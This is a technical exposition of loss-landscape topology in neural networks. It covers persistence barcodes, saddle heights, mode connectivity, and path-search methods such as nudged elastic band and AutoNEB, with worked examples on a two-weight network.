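A bar's length measures how far the loss must rise to leave a minimum, but not how much lower the loss is after crossing. In the two-weight network both branches have a loss of exactly zero, so under the path definition neither has a finite bar. The elder rule can't choose between them either. *Persistence Pairing Graphs* (2026) notes that the tree of merging lakes doesn't determine which branch continues when two start at equal values, and the usual practice is to end one arbitrarily. If one branch were higher by a billionth, it would have a bar of length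 ½, although crossing would lower the loss by only a billionth. This problem arises on a huge scale with reordered copies of the same network, which all have exactly the same loss.

Training may also stop somewhere other than a minimum, as it does in the channels of Martinelli and colleagues. Akhtiamov and Thomson trained small networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and computed the Hessian at the end of each run. A convolutional network with 552 weights had about 233 negative eigenvalues on MNIST. Most of the eigenvalues were close to zero, and the researchers call these experiments preliminary. A path can go down from such an end point without climbing first, so the end point's bar has length zero. The run may still be in a valley that is separated from better ones and whose floor is somewhat below the loss at which training stopped.

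### The TO-score and convexity

Barannikov and colleagues summarise the barcode in one number, the Topological Obstructions score or TO-score. They plot each finite bar as a point in the plane, with its lower end as one coordinate and its upper end as the other. A bar of length zero lies on the diagonal. An ideal loss with a single minimum has no finite bars, and the score is the distance of the actual barcode from this ideal one. It equals the distance of the furthest point from the diagonal:

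TO-score = (length of the longest finite bar) / √2

The row of three minima has bars of length 0.40 and 0.10, so its score is 0.40/√2, or about 0.283. Only the longest bar counts, so the score would be the same if both bars had length 0.40.

A theorem in *Loss Barcode* describes the case in which all obstructions vanish. It assumes that:

- the loss is continuous and piecewise smooth on a domain with at least five dimensions;
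- the loss rises towards the boundary of the domain, with the gradient pointing outward there;
- the TO-score is zero in every index.

An arbitrarily small smooth change then makes the loss convex, up to a smooth change of coordinates. (The printed theorem has the opposite sign at the boundary, but the proof needs the gradient to point outward there, as the paper's appendix assumes elsewhere.) The proof first perturbs the loss so that all critical points except the global minimum form pairs with nearly equal losses. Classical theorems from topology allow these pairs to cancel, which leaves one minimum. The gradient flow then shrinks the whole domain into the bowl around it.

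The condition on every index is needed because minima alone don't determine the surface's shape. For example, suppose a hill is surrounded by a circular moat, with one lowest point in the moat and a slight rise on the opposite side. This surface has only one minimum, so its barcode of minima has no finite bar. But as water fills the moat, the two ends of the lake meet at the top of the rise, an index-1 saddle, and form a ring. The hole in the ring fills at the hilltop, which is a maximum. The range of loss between these two events is a bar of index 1. No change of coordinates makes this surface convex, because a convex function has neither saddles nor isolated hilltops.

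Practical calculations cover only the barcode of minima, so a measured score of zero doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Barannikov and colleagues infer more loosely that the shorter the bars, the more the loss resembles a convex function up to reparameterisation. Even a loss that is convex after reparameterisation can be slow to train, because gradient descent runs in the original coordinates. For example, x²/(1 + x²) has one minimum, and the coordinate u = x/√(1 + x²) turns it into u², which is convex. But at x = 100 the slope of the original function is about 0.000002, so gradient descent hardly moves.

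### Joining paths

Any path that a search finds gives an upper bound on the height, because the best path may be lower. Draxler and colleagues use a simple rule to improve these bounds. Follow a path from A to B and then one from B to C. The result is a path from A to C, and its highest point is the higher of the two peaks. Hence

height(A, C) ≤ the larger of height(A, B) and height(B, C)

Mathematicians call a quantity that obeys this rule ultrametric. The rule holds for any order of the three minima, so the two largest of the three true heights must be equal. If one of three measured peaks is higher than both of the others, the search that found it missed a lower route.

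Suppose that minima A, B and C have losses of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and that the searched paths peak at 0.30 between A and B, 0.12 between B and C, and 0.20 between A and C. The path from A to B through C peaks at 0.20, so the height between A and B is at most 0.20, and the estimate of 0.30 from the direct search is too high.

The error affects the barcode because the algorithm in *Loss Barcode* computes each bar from direct paths to sampled minima with lower loss. A is the only sampled minimum with lower loss than B. The algorithm leaves out the detour through C because C has a higher loss than B.

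| | Direct paths only | With joined paths |
|---|---|---|
| Bar of A | [0.02, ∞) | [0.02, ∞) |
| Bar of B | [0.05, 0.30] | [0.05, 0.20] |
| Bar of C | [0.08, 0.12] | [0.08, 0.12] |
| TO-score | 0.25/√2 = 0.177 | 0.15/√2 = 0.106 |

Joining paths lowers the score by 40% without any new search. The definition of h(p) allows this because a path may pass through any minimum.

The rule also saves computation. Ten minima form 45 pairs, but nine paths connecting one minimum to each of the others already give a bound for every pair. Draxler and colleagues treat the minima as nodes of a graph and the searched paths as edges, each weighted by its peak. They keep the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the minima with the smallest total weight. The highest edge on the tree's route between two minima is the best bound the known paths provide for that pair. In the example, the tree contains the edges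 BC and AC but not AB.

To improve the tree, the researchers remove its highest edge, which splits the minima into two groups, and search for a path between an untried pair of minima, one from each group. They repeat this until they have searched every pair or reached their computing limit. Each search takes about as much computation as training the network once, so it matters which pairs they choose.

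### Straight lines and sharpness

Measuring the loss along the straight line between two networks takes less computation than searching for a path. It gives a linear barrier, which has more than one definition. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Frankle and colleagues, the highest loss on the line minus the average of the two end losses. *Manifold Metric* (2024) uses the one from Entezari and colleagues, the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the linear interpolation of the end losses at the same point.

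The two definitions agree when the end losses are equal. If the loss rises steadily from 0.02 at one end to 0.08 at the other, the first formula gives 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 and the second gives 0.

The straight line is one of the paths in the min-max definition, so its peak can't be lower than the saddle height. If the peak is low, the saddle must be low too, but the saddle can also be low when the peak is high. In the two-weight network, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are on the same branch, so the saddle height between them is zero. The midpoint of the straight line is (5.05, 5.05), where the product of the weights is 25.5 and the loss is about 300. Points further out on the branch give higher peaks. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, derive similar examples in which the linear barrier is unbounded.

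Trained networks show the same gap between the barrier on a straight line and the barrier on a curved path. Akhtiamov and Thomson note that accuracy on the straight line between two networks can fall to 20–30% even when both networks exceed 90%. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes two solutions, found from different random starts, with a high barrier on the straight line and a flat curved path between them. The existence of low curved paths between separately trained networks is called mode connectivity. Linear mode connectivity, where the straight line itself stays low, is rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), it typically requires that the two networks share the early part of their training or that the neurons of one be reordered to match the other.

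Reordering a network's hidden units changes neither the function it computes nor the length of its bar, but it can make the linear barrier much smaller, because that barrier depends on position in weight space. Ainsworth and colleagues used reordering to remove the barrier almost completely in very wide networks. Kiss and colleagues found that for the image classifier ResNet-20, the barrier stayed large after reordering at both the standard width and twice that width.

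Sharpness, the curvature of the loss around a minimum, enters the linear barrier directly. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives an approximation for two networks that branched from a common starting point. If d is the vector from one to the other and H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians at the two ends, the barrier at the midpoint is about

⅛ · dᵀ · ½(H₁ + H₂) · d

with an error that grows as the cube of the distance. For nearby networks the linear barrier thus combines squared distance with curvature. For distant ones the approximation fails. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight network it gives 2, while the true value is ½.

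Saddle height has no such link to sharpness. At a minimum (a, 1/a) of the two-weight network, the only non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is a² + 1/a². That is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), but the saddle to the other branch is ½ higher than both points. Larger networks can also have sharp and flat regions at almost the same loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) placed image classifiers on low-loss paths and let SGD move them only along the path. The networks drifted towards flatter parts, more strongly when the training noise was larger. Noise can therefore keep a run in one part of a path even when the path has almost no barrier.

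The two quantities can also change in opposite directions during training. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) measured both for language models at several stages of training. They measured saddle height by averaging the climb from each minimum to the saddle where its lake first merges with another, weighted by the size of the lake. Between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, this average fell for one of the five random seeds while the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rose. But they computed the average on a two-dimensional slice of 11 by 11 points. Restricting paths to a slice can raise the saddle between two points but never lower it, so a saddle on the slice may be far above the true one.

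### Drawing the merges

A disconnectivity graph shows which minima become connected as the loss threshold rises. Chemists devised it for the energies of molecules. The vertical axis is the loss, and each minimum is the lower end of a branch. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, drew such graphs for small networks that learn the exclusive-or function. At each of a series of regularly spaced thresholds, they grouped the minima that paths can connect without exceeding that threshold. Two branches join at the lowest threshold at which their minima are in the same group. The horizontal order of the branches has no meaning.

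With thresholds every 0.05, B and C from the example join in the graph at 0.15, the first threshold above 0.12, and A joins them at 0.20. The barcode contains the exact values but doesn't show which minima merged. The bars would be the same if C had merged with A at 0.12 and B had joined them at 0.20.

Niroomand and colleagues contrast two shapes. In a single funnel, the branches join one main stem that leads down to the global minimum, which is then easy to find. In the other, many low minima hang from separate branches, and the global minimum is hard to find. They note that this need not be a problem for machine learning, because any of the low minima may be good enough.

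The graphs omit some barriers. Mehta and colleagues merged minima with identical losses into one branch, so their graphs don't show the saddles between reordered copies of a network. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) describes how a deep group of minima can also absorb higher ones early and hide the structure among them, because groups always join at the lowest available crossing.

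A graph's accuracy also depends on the sample of minima and saddles used to build it. *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster* explains that finding a lower saddle between two minima moves their junction down the graph. The researchers ran 25,403 saddle searches, of which 21,515 converged, reaching 8,633 different saddles. They took the many repeats as a sign that the sample was adequate. Draxler and colleagues used ten minima for each neural network architecture.

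## How a path search finds a saddle

A path search needs a starting path between the two trained networks, usually the straight line. Draxler and colleagues used the nudged elastic band, a search method from chemistry. Chemists apply it to the energy of a group of atoms, where each minimum is a stable arrangement and the saddle between two minima determines how often the atoms switch from one to the other. Henkelman and Jónsson (2000), in *Improved tangent estimate in the nudged elastic band method*, describe a typical path as a chain of 4 to 20 intermediate arrangements. For a neural network, each member of the chain is a complete setting of the weights, called a pivot.

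### Why plain springs fail

The two end pivots stay at the trained networks, and the search moves the others. If each pivot simply ran downhill, they would all end up in the valleys, with none left near the pass. Springs between neighbouring pivots could hold the chain together. The search would then minimise

E = Σ L(pᵢ) + ½k·Σ |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ|²

where pᵢ is pivot number i and k is the stiffness of the springs. Draxler and colleagues explain that soft springs let the pivots slide off the pass, while stiff ones pull the path straight and make it cut corners. The two-weight network, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², shows both failures with a single movable pivot.

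Suppose the ends are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the saddle is the origin, at a loss of ½. For a pivot at (t, t), E is ½(t² − 1)² + 2kt² plus a constant. If k is below ½, the pivot slides away from the origin to one side until t² = 1 − 2k. With k = 0.1, it stops at t = 0.89, where the loss is 0.02. Using the loss at the highest pivot as the saddle height would then give 0.02 instead of 0.5.

Suppose the ends are (2, ½) and (½, 2), which lie on the same branch of minima. A curved valley floor joins them at zero loss, so the saddle height is zero. With k = 10, the springs keep the pivot from reaching the valley floor at (1, 1) and hold it near (1.22, 1.22), where the loss is 0.12. Even with k = ½, the lowest value that kept the pivot on the pass in the previous example, the loss at the pivot is 0.013.

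### Nudging

In 1998 Jónsson, Mills and Jacobsen removed the conflict by letting each force act in only one direction. Let τ be a vector of length 1 that points along the path at a pivot. The loss moves the pivot only at right angles to the path, with the force

F = −(∇L − (∇L·τ)τ)

The term in brackets is the gradient without its component along τ. The springs act only along τ, so they control the spacing of the pivots and can't pull the path inward where it bends. Henkelman and Jónsson note that the spring stiffness can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude without changing where the chain settles.

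The chain stops moving sideways when F is zero at every pivot. The gradient then has no component perpendicular to the path, so the path is a minimum energy path. At the highest point of such a path, the gradient also has no component along the path, so the whole gradient is zero and the point is critical.

The result depends on a good estimate of τ. Early versions took the direction from a pivot's two neighbours, and the chain sometimes developed kinks that never settled. Henkelman and Jónsson traced the kinks to a feedback between pivots. Suppose the pivots are a distance R apart and one of them strays sideways by a small distance d. The estimated direction at the next pivot then tilts by d/2R, because the two points that determine it are 2R apart. If the slope along the path is S, a sideways force of S·d/2R leaks into F. The valley walls push back with a force C·d, where C is their curvature.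 The chain is stable only if

S < 2CR

Adding pivots makes R smaller, so a chain with enough pivots always becomes unstable. On a test surface where the formula gave a limit of 12 pivots, a chain of 11 converged smoothly, while a chain of 13 swung widely before settling.

Their remedy is to use only the neighbour with the higher loss:

τ points along pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ if L(pᵢ₊₁) > L(pᵢ₋₁), and along pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ otherwise

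This works because a minimum energy path is easy to follow down from a saddle, while a route up from a minimum will probably miss the saddle. At a pivot that is higher or lower than both neighbours, Henkelman and Jónsson blend the two directions, with weights that depend on the differences in loss. Draxler and colleagues use the simpler two-case rule everywhere. In *Loss Barcode*, Barannikov and colleagues subtract the average of the gradient's components along the two adjoining segments. This matches the formula for F exactly only where the path is straight.

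Draxler and colleagues could not find a stiffness that worked across different loss surfaces and numbers of pivots, so they dropped the springs. At each step they move the pivots along the path to restore the chosen spacing, then apply F. This is the string method, which *String Method for the Study of Rare Events* introduced in 2002 as an alternative to the elastic band. In *Optimization-based string method for finding minimum energy path*, Samanta and E (2010) developed a version that minimises the energy within the plane perpendicular to the path at each point, so any fast minimisation algorithm can replace plain descent.

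### One step by hand

On the two-weight network, the straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) is already a minimum energy path, so this example starts from a bent path to show the method working. The path has three movable pivots at (0.85, 0.2), (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.2, −0.85), and the learning rate is 0.5.

At the pivot (0.85, 0.2), w₁w₂ − 1 is −0.83, so the gradient is (−0.166, −0.706). The neighbour with the higher loss is (0.4, −0.4). The vector to it is (−0.45, −0.6), and normalizing it gives τ = (−0.6, −0.8). The gradient's component along τ is 0.664. Removing it leaves (0.232, −0.174), so F = (−0.232, 0.174).

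The middle pivot has a higher loss than its two neighbours, whose losses are equal. Blending the two directions makes τ point along the diagonal. The gradient at the middle pivot is (0.464, −0.464), which is perpendicular to the diagonal, so F is the full downhill force.

| Pivot | Loss | F | New position | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.2) | 0.344 | (−0.232, 0.174) | (0.734, 0.287) | 0.311 |
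| (0.4, −0.4) | 0.673 | (−0.464, 0.464) | (0.168, −0.168) | 0.529 |
| (−0.2, −0.85) | 0.344 | (−0.174, 0.232) | (−0.287, −0.734) | 0.311 |

The outer pivots moved sideways towards the diagonal, and their loss hardly changed. The full gradient would have moved the pivot at (0.85, 0.2) to (0.93, 0.55), where the loss is 0.12, on its way down to the valley. The four segments now have lengths of 0.76, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.76, and the next iteration begins by evening them out to about 0.74. Over the next two steps, the middle pivot approaches the origin and its loss falls to 0.507 and then 0.502.

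The middle pivot ends up on the saddle only because the starting path was symmetric. With four movable pivots evenly spaced along the diagonal, the two highest would be at (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2). The loss is 0.46 at both, and the saddle lies between them.

### Adding pivots where they are needed

Using more pivots traces the path more closely but requires more computation, because each pivot needs its own gradient at every step. The number needed isn't known in advance, so AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band), which Kolsbjerg and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts with a few pivots and adds more during the search.

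After each cycle, Draxler and colleagues measure the loss at nine points between every pair of neighbouring pivots and compare each value with a linear interpolation between the two pivots' losses. If the measured loss exceeds the interpolated value by more than 20% of the range of losses over all the pivots, they insert a new pivot there. (The inequality printed in their appendix is reversed.) They add at most one pivot per segment in each cycle, starting with the largest excesses.

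For example, suppose the pivots' losses range from 0.02 to 0.52, so the threshold is 0.10. Halfway between pivots with losses of 0.12 and 0.20, interpolation predicts 0.16. AutoNEB would add a pivot there if the measured loss were 0.30, which is 0.14 above the prediction, but not if it were 0.24, which is only 0.08 above. In the chain of four pivots on the diagonal, the saddle is 0.04 above the interpolated value, about 8.5% of the range, so AutoNEB would not add a pivot there. The reported height must therefore take into account the loss between pivots.

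The search runs for 14 cycles, and the learning rate falls as it goes:

| Cycles | Steps per cycle | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In a typical search between two ResNet-20 networks, the path cut one or two corners after the first cycle. By the end of the fourth cycle, the added pivots had reduced the highest loss by a factor of five, and the first cycle at a learning rate of 0.01 then halved it. The last four cycles did not reduce it much further. Updating the pivots in parallel shortens the search, but the total computation is still about that of one training run.

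Shorter schedules can also work. The image classifiers in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* trained for 200 epochs each, and four AutoNEB cycles totaling 25 epochs found paths between them with no loss barrier.

A search can still end on a path with a needlessly high peak, and Draxler and colleagues use the spanning tree to replace such paths. Suppose searches from minimum A to three others find paths whose loss peaks at 0.30 to B, 0.05 to C and 0.06 to D. These three paths form the tree, so every route to B in the tree includes the path that peaks at 0.30. Draxler and colleagues remove that path and search from B to C or D instead. If the path from B to C peaks at 0.07, it replaces the old one, and the bounds for all three pairs that include B fall from 0.30 to 0.07. If the new path is no better, the old one goes back into the tree. The procedure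 can stop once the remaining peaks are all similar.

### Training a whole curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found low paths at about the same time with a simpler method. Instead of a long chain they use a curve with one adjustable point θ, which is itself a full set of weights. The curve can be two straight segments that meet at θ, or a quadratic Bezier curve between the trained networks w₁ and w₂ (here whole weight settings):

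φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w₂, for t from 0 to 1

Each training step draws a random t, computes the weights φ(t), and finds the gradient of the loss there on a mini-batch. It then updates θ using this gradient times 2t(1 − t), the coefficient of θ in φ(t). An epoch usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training because each step evaluates only one network.

The method minimises the average loss along the curve, but the saddle height depends on the maximum. Suppose one path has a loss of 0.02 except for 1% of its length, where the loss is 1, and another has a constant loss of 0.05. The first path has the lower average, about 0.03, so the method would end up with it even though its peak is 20 times as high. To check for such spikes, Garipov and colleagues evaluated every finished curve at 121 evenly spaced points. For the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the training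 loss peaked at 2.57 on the straight line and at 0.04 on the Bezier curve.

Batch normalisation complicates measuring the loss along the curve. It rescales a network's activations using their averages and spreads, which training accumulates for the trained network but not for the networks along the curve. Garipov and colleagues recompute these statistics at each point with an extra pass over the data, so that the measured loss doesn't depend on statistics from a different network.

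Path searches can find different curves between the same two networks. Two searches for a one-bend path between the same pair of VGG-16 networks used different random seeds. Both started with the bend at the midpoint of the straight line between the networks, but the bends ended up 29.6 apart. The networks were 50 apart.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, use FourierPathFinder, a newer method with more adjustable points. It adds ten sine waves, each multiplied by its own adjustable set of weights, to the straight line between the trained networks. The waves are zero at both ends, so the trained networks stay fixed. The algorithm minimises the total loss at 50 points along the path plus a small penalty on the squared distances between them. It computes every gradient on the whole dataset, which removes mini-batch noise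 and is practical because the networks have only tens of thousands of weights.

The penalty has the same form as the plain springs, and the method keeps the part of the gradient that points along the path. The 50 points can therefore spread apart where the path crosses a pass, which lowers the total loss without lowering the pass. Yu and Morozov measure the path's height as the highest loss among the same 50 points, so they would miss a narrow peak between two of them.

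### Testing one loss level at a time

Freeman and Bruna developed a search that tests whether two networks can be connected below a chosen loss L₀. Their dynamic string sampling begins by training both networks to L₀ and checking the loss along the straight line between them. If the loss on the line exceeds L₀, the algorithm takes a point on it, either the middle or a local peak, and trains the network at that point until its loss falls to L₀. The trained point becomes a bead on the string. The algorithm then repeats the test on the lines on either side of the bead, and continues until the loss exceeds L₀ on none of the lines.

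If the procedure finishes, the two networks are connected below L₀, but they may be connected even if it doesn't finish. In the two-weight network, the level L₀ = 0.1 separates the two branches. Every bead that reaches this loss lies on one branch or the other, so one line always crosses between them. The algorithm would keep adding beads forever, and a user who stopped it could not tell whether the branches were disconnected or the search was slow. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the depth of the recursion, but in practice it grew much more slowly, at least down to some critical value of L₀.

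Freeman and Bruna tried the method on small regression networks, image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network that predicts the next word. They connected the pairs for every dataset and architecture except a counterexample they had constructed. They also measured the length of each path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, a ratio that is 1 for a convex loss because a straight path always suffices. The ratio stayed low at high values of L₀. Below some threshold it grew roughly as a power law, and the number of beads increased too. On MNIST the ratio stayed very low even near the best accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it was large at a modest accuracy of 80%.

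The losses in these experiments come from a restricted test set, so they describe the test loss surface rather than the training loss surface. A valley with many bends requires many beads even if its floor is level, so the number of beads does not measure height.

### Covering the whole surface with points

For a network with only a few weights, a search can examine all paths at once. In their 2019 paper, Barannikov and colleagues sample random points in a box in weight space and connect each to its near neighbours. They then add the points in order of increasing loss, in the same way that a rising flood would cover them:

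- A point with no neighbours among those already added starts a new cluster and counts as a minimum.
- A point whose added neighbours all belong to one cluster joins that cluster.
- A point with neighbours in several clusters merges them and counts as a saddle.

The elder rule then decides which bars end at each merger. For example, five points in a row might have losses 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The points at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 each start a cluster. The point at 0.5 merges the clusters that started at 0.1 and 0.2, which gives the bar [0.2, 0.5]. The point at 0.6 then merges this cluster with the one that started at 0.4, which gives the bar [0.4, 0.6]. The bar that starts at 0.1 never ends.

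For N points, the merging takes at most on the order of N·log N operations. Barannikov and colleagues ran it with up to 10⁸ points and in up to 15 dimensions. The error in the barcode is less than Cε, where C is an upper bound on the slope of the loss and every position in the box is within ε of a sampled point. In D dimensions, ε shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D). With 10⁸ points, this factor is 0.0001 in two dimensions but about 0.3 in 15, where halving it takes 32,768 times as many points.

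The networks in the experiments learned a function of a single input, and the largest had seven hidden neurons, with three in the first layer and two in each of the next two. The method compares every route through the sampled points, so it cannot settle on a poor one as a path search can. But a link between two neighbouring points can jump over a thin ridge, so the method's saddle heights can be too low as well as too high. For deep networks, Barannikov and colleagues used path searches instead.

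### What the highest point on a path is worth

The peak loss on a path is an upper bound on the saddle height even if the search went badly, but the measured peak must be the true one. This requires measuring the loss on the full training set, and between pivots as well as at them. If the slope never exceeds C and the sampled points are a distance s apart, the loss between two neighboring points can rise at most Cs/2 above the higher of them. Draxler and colleagues say they can't bound the slope of a network's loss, so they sample their paths densely.

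A bound on the saddle's height can be far too high, because a search only improves the path it already has. If a hill stands between two valleys with a pass on either side, a path that starts slightly north of the summit slides to the northern pass, even if the southern one is lower. Draxler and colleagues call the results local minimum energy paths and expect better settings of AutoNEB to find lower ones. A curve with a single bend is also confined to the plane through its two ends and the bend.

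As with the straight line, a low peak proves that the saddle is low, while a high peak may only mean that the search failed. In *Loss Barcode*, Barannikov and colleagues trained a language model with 10 million weights from four random seeds, and the runs ended at two levels of loss. Bezier curves between the levels still had high peaks after the search had used five times the training budget of the networks. The researchers conclude that a low path is much harder to find for such models, or may not exist. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because ruling out a low path requires a lower bound on the peak of every path. The two-weight network has such a bound because every path between the branches crosses w₁ = 0, but no similar argument is known for a language model.

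Mini-batches also add errors. Draxler and colleagues move each pivot using the loss on a random batch, so the pivots jitter around the valley floor. At the learning rate of 0.1, they found regions between the pivots with lower loss than the pivots. The jitter shrank when the learning rate fell, which is one reason the loss dropped sharply at that stage. They computed the final losses on the full training set. A maximum over batch estimates would be biased upwards, because it tends to come from a pivot whose batch gave an unusually high loss.

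The same noise affects the ends of the path. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* found that the loss along a path was often lower than at the trained networks, and explains that neighbouring pivots hold each other in place, so the noise affects them less. The trained networks had therefore not reached the bottom of their valleys, and measuring a barrier from their loss underestimates its height.

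### Checking that the highest point is a saddle

Even a good upper bound may not be the loss at a critical point. The simplest check is to measure the loss at more points near the top of the path. The next is to compute the full gradient there, which should be zero. A small gradient is not enough, because the point may only be gradient-flat. At an index-1 saddle, the Hessian should also have exactly one negative eigenvalue. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues can be found by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which doesn't require storing the whole matrix. Counting the negative eigenvalues is harder in a large network, because many eigenvalues are close to zero.

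Chemists go further and move a pivot onto the saddle. Henkelman, Uberuaga and Jónsson (2000), in *A climbing image nudged elastic band method for finding saddle points*, run the ordinary method for a few iterations and then change the force on the highest pivot to

F = −∇L + 2(∇L·τ)τ

This reverses the component of the gradient along the path, so the pivot climbs along the path and descends in all other directions. The rule is the same as in the index-1 saddle search, with τ in place of the most strongly downward direction. In the two-weight network, one such step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the pivot from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.104, 0.104) and raises its loss from 0.461 to 0.489.

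Henkelman and colleagues tested this on methane splitting on an iridium surface. The barrier was narrow compared with the path, and the ordinary method underestimated its height because it had to interpolate the peak from eight pivots. The climbing version gave a significantly higher value, and the two methods' amounts of computation were within 10% of each other. As another shortcut, Henkelman and Jónsson suggest stopping the elastic band early and starting a separate saddle search from its highest point.

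Searches that converge to saddles of neural networks have mostly been run on very small networks. *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* (2026) tests its search on a 13-dimensional set of saddles, built by splitting neurons of a network with 30 weights. The strongest curvature there is about 346,000 times the weakest non-zero curvature, which makes plain descent very slow. *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee* (2025) uses noisy gradients, like those from mini-batches, instead of exact ones, and includes a test on a linear network.

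Searches between large networks seldom include checks of this kind. Draxler and colleagues report the loss at the top of each path but not the gradient norm or the Hessian there. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all eigenvalues, but neither shows whether the loss curves downward in any direction. The researchers estimated the sum from the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian near a minimum and has no negative eigenvalues. For networks with millions of weights, a published saddle height is therefore the highest loss measured on the best path that a search found.

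## Saddle height and escape from a poor minimum

A saddle can trap a training run only if the run has settled on the wrong side of it. The argument that high saddles make networks hard to train therefore begins with a run in a poor minimum. It has four premises:

- Training can settle near a poor minimum, one whose loss is well above what the network could reach.
- Any continuous path from there to a lower loss must climb at least the length of the minimum's bar.
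- Training steps are noisy, and the time until noise carries the run over the barrier grows steeply with the height of the climb.
- The height that a path search measures is close to the true one.

If all of these statements hold, networks with longer measured bars should take longer to train or finish with a higher loss. The statement about continuous paths follows from the definition of a bar. The others depend on the network and the training method, and real training moves in discrete steps, not along a continuous path.

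### How often a run needs to escape

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, looked for signs that successful runs had got past poor minima. They measured the loss along the straight line from random initial weights to trained weights for seven models, including digit classifiers, a convolutional image classifier and a recurrent network that predicts the next word. (A linear barrier is measured along the line between two trained networks instead.)

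On most of these lines the loss fell steadily from start to finish, even when they measured it at finer intervals, so SGD could have reached the trained weights without climbing. The exceptions were mild. The convolutional network had a wide but low barrier near its initial weights, perhaps because those weights were too large. A generative model had a poor minimum on the line, but SGD passed far around it. In one digit classifier, a low, steep wall kept SGD in a narrow canyon away from the line. The researchers found no evidence that minima or saddles had slowed SGD. They suspected more ordinary causes of slow training, such as curvature that differs greatly between directions and noise in the gradient estimates.

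They had chosen models that performed well, so their sample could not have included a run stuck in a poor minimum. They point out that SGD may work well only where it meets no obstacles.

The steady fall also depends on how the network is trained. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, repeated the test on many more networks. Among digit and clothing classifiers trained with SGD, the loss never rose along the line at learning rates up to 0.03, but it rose for 71% of the networks trained at a learning rate of 1. Adam and batch normalisation also made a rise more common. The networks with a barrier on the line trained without much difficulty, so such a barrier doesn't reliably indicate that a network is hard to train.

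Lucas and colleagues also compared ten clothing classifiers. They found barriers between the trained networks, but none between any two initial settings or between any initial setting and any trained network. A run from any of these starts could thus go downhill to any of the ten solutions, and the barriers would matter only if it had to move between solutions. There may be no reason to do so, since Goodfellow and colleagues also found barriers between solutions from different random seeds, but those solutions seemed to differ in how they broke the symmetry of the saddle at the origin, not in quality.

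A saddle also can't confine a run until the run's loss falls below it, which may happen only late in training. Still, some runs get stuck, like the language models that ended at the higher of two loss levels.

### Jumping over a barrier

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so it can land on the far side of a barrier without ever visiting the top. A loss with one weight and two equal wells shows when this happens:

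L = ¼(x² − 1)²

The minima are at x = 1 and x = −1, and the barrier at x = 0 has a height of ¼. The curvature at each minimum is 2, so close to the minimum each step multiplies the distance from it by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. Suppose a run starts in the right-hand well:

- If η is below 1, the distance shrinks and the run converges.
- If η is between 1 and about 1.6, the run swings back and forth, and neither settles nor leaves.
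- If η is above about 1.6, a swing eventually carries almost every run across x = 0.

Barannikov and colleagues found the same three regimes with noiseless gradient descent on degree-six polynomials. They then fixed the first five derivatives at a local minimum and varied only the height of the barrier next to it, which left the surface close to the minimum almost unchanged. The smallest learning rate that allowed escape rose about linearly with the length of the bar, but the number of steps before escape followed no clear pattern.

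The linear relation seems to support the use of bar length as a measure of difficulty, but it depends on how the barrier is raised. The two-well loss allows other ways:

| Surface | Barrier | Curvature at the minima | Learning rate needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼(x² − 1)² | 0.25 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Wells ten times as far apart, same curvature | 25 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Original wells, loss doubled | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 |

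In the second row the barrier is a hundred times as high, but every step is ten times as long, so the run crosses at the same learning rate. In the third row a higher barrier is easier to jump, because doubling the loss also doubles the slopes. Whether a run can jump out therefore depends on the curvature at the minimum and the width of the well, as well as on bar length.

Some evidence suggests that such jumps happen in real networks. Lucas and colleagues found a barrier on the line from initial to trained weights at large learning rates but not at small ones, and they suggest that the large rates carried their networks over it. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) studied a schedule that repeatedly resets the learning rate to a high value. Some researchers had attributed its success to each reset freeing the run from one local minimum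 and letting it find another. Gotmare and colleagues found that the runs did tend to pass over barriers, as judged by the loss on the line between earlier and later weights, but their experiments did not support the claim that the runs converged to a series of minima and escaped from them.

### Waiting for noise

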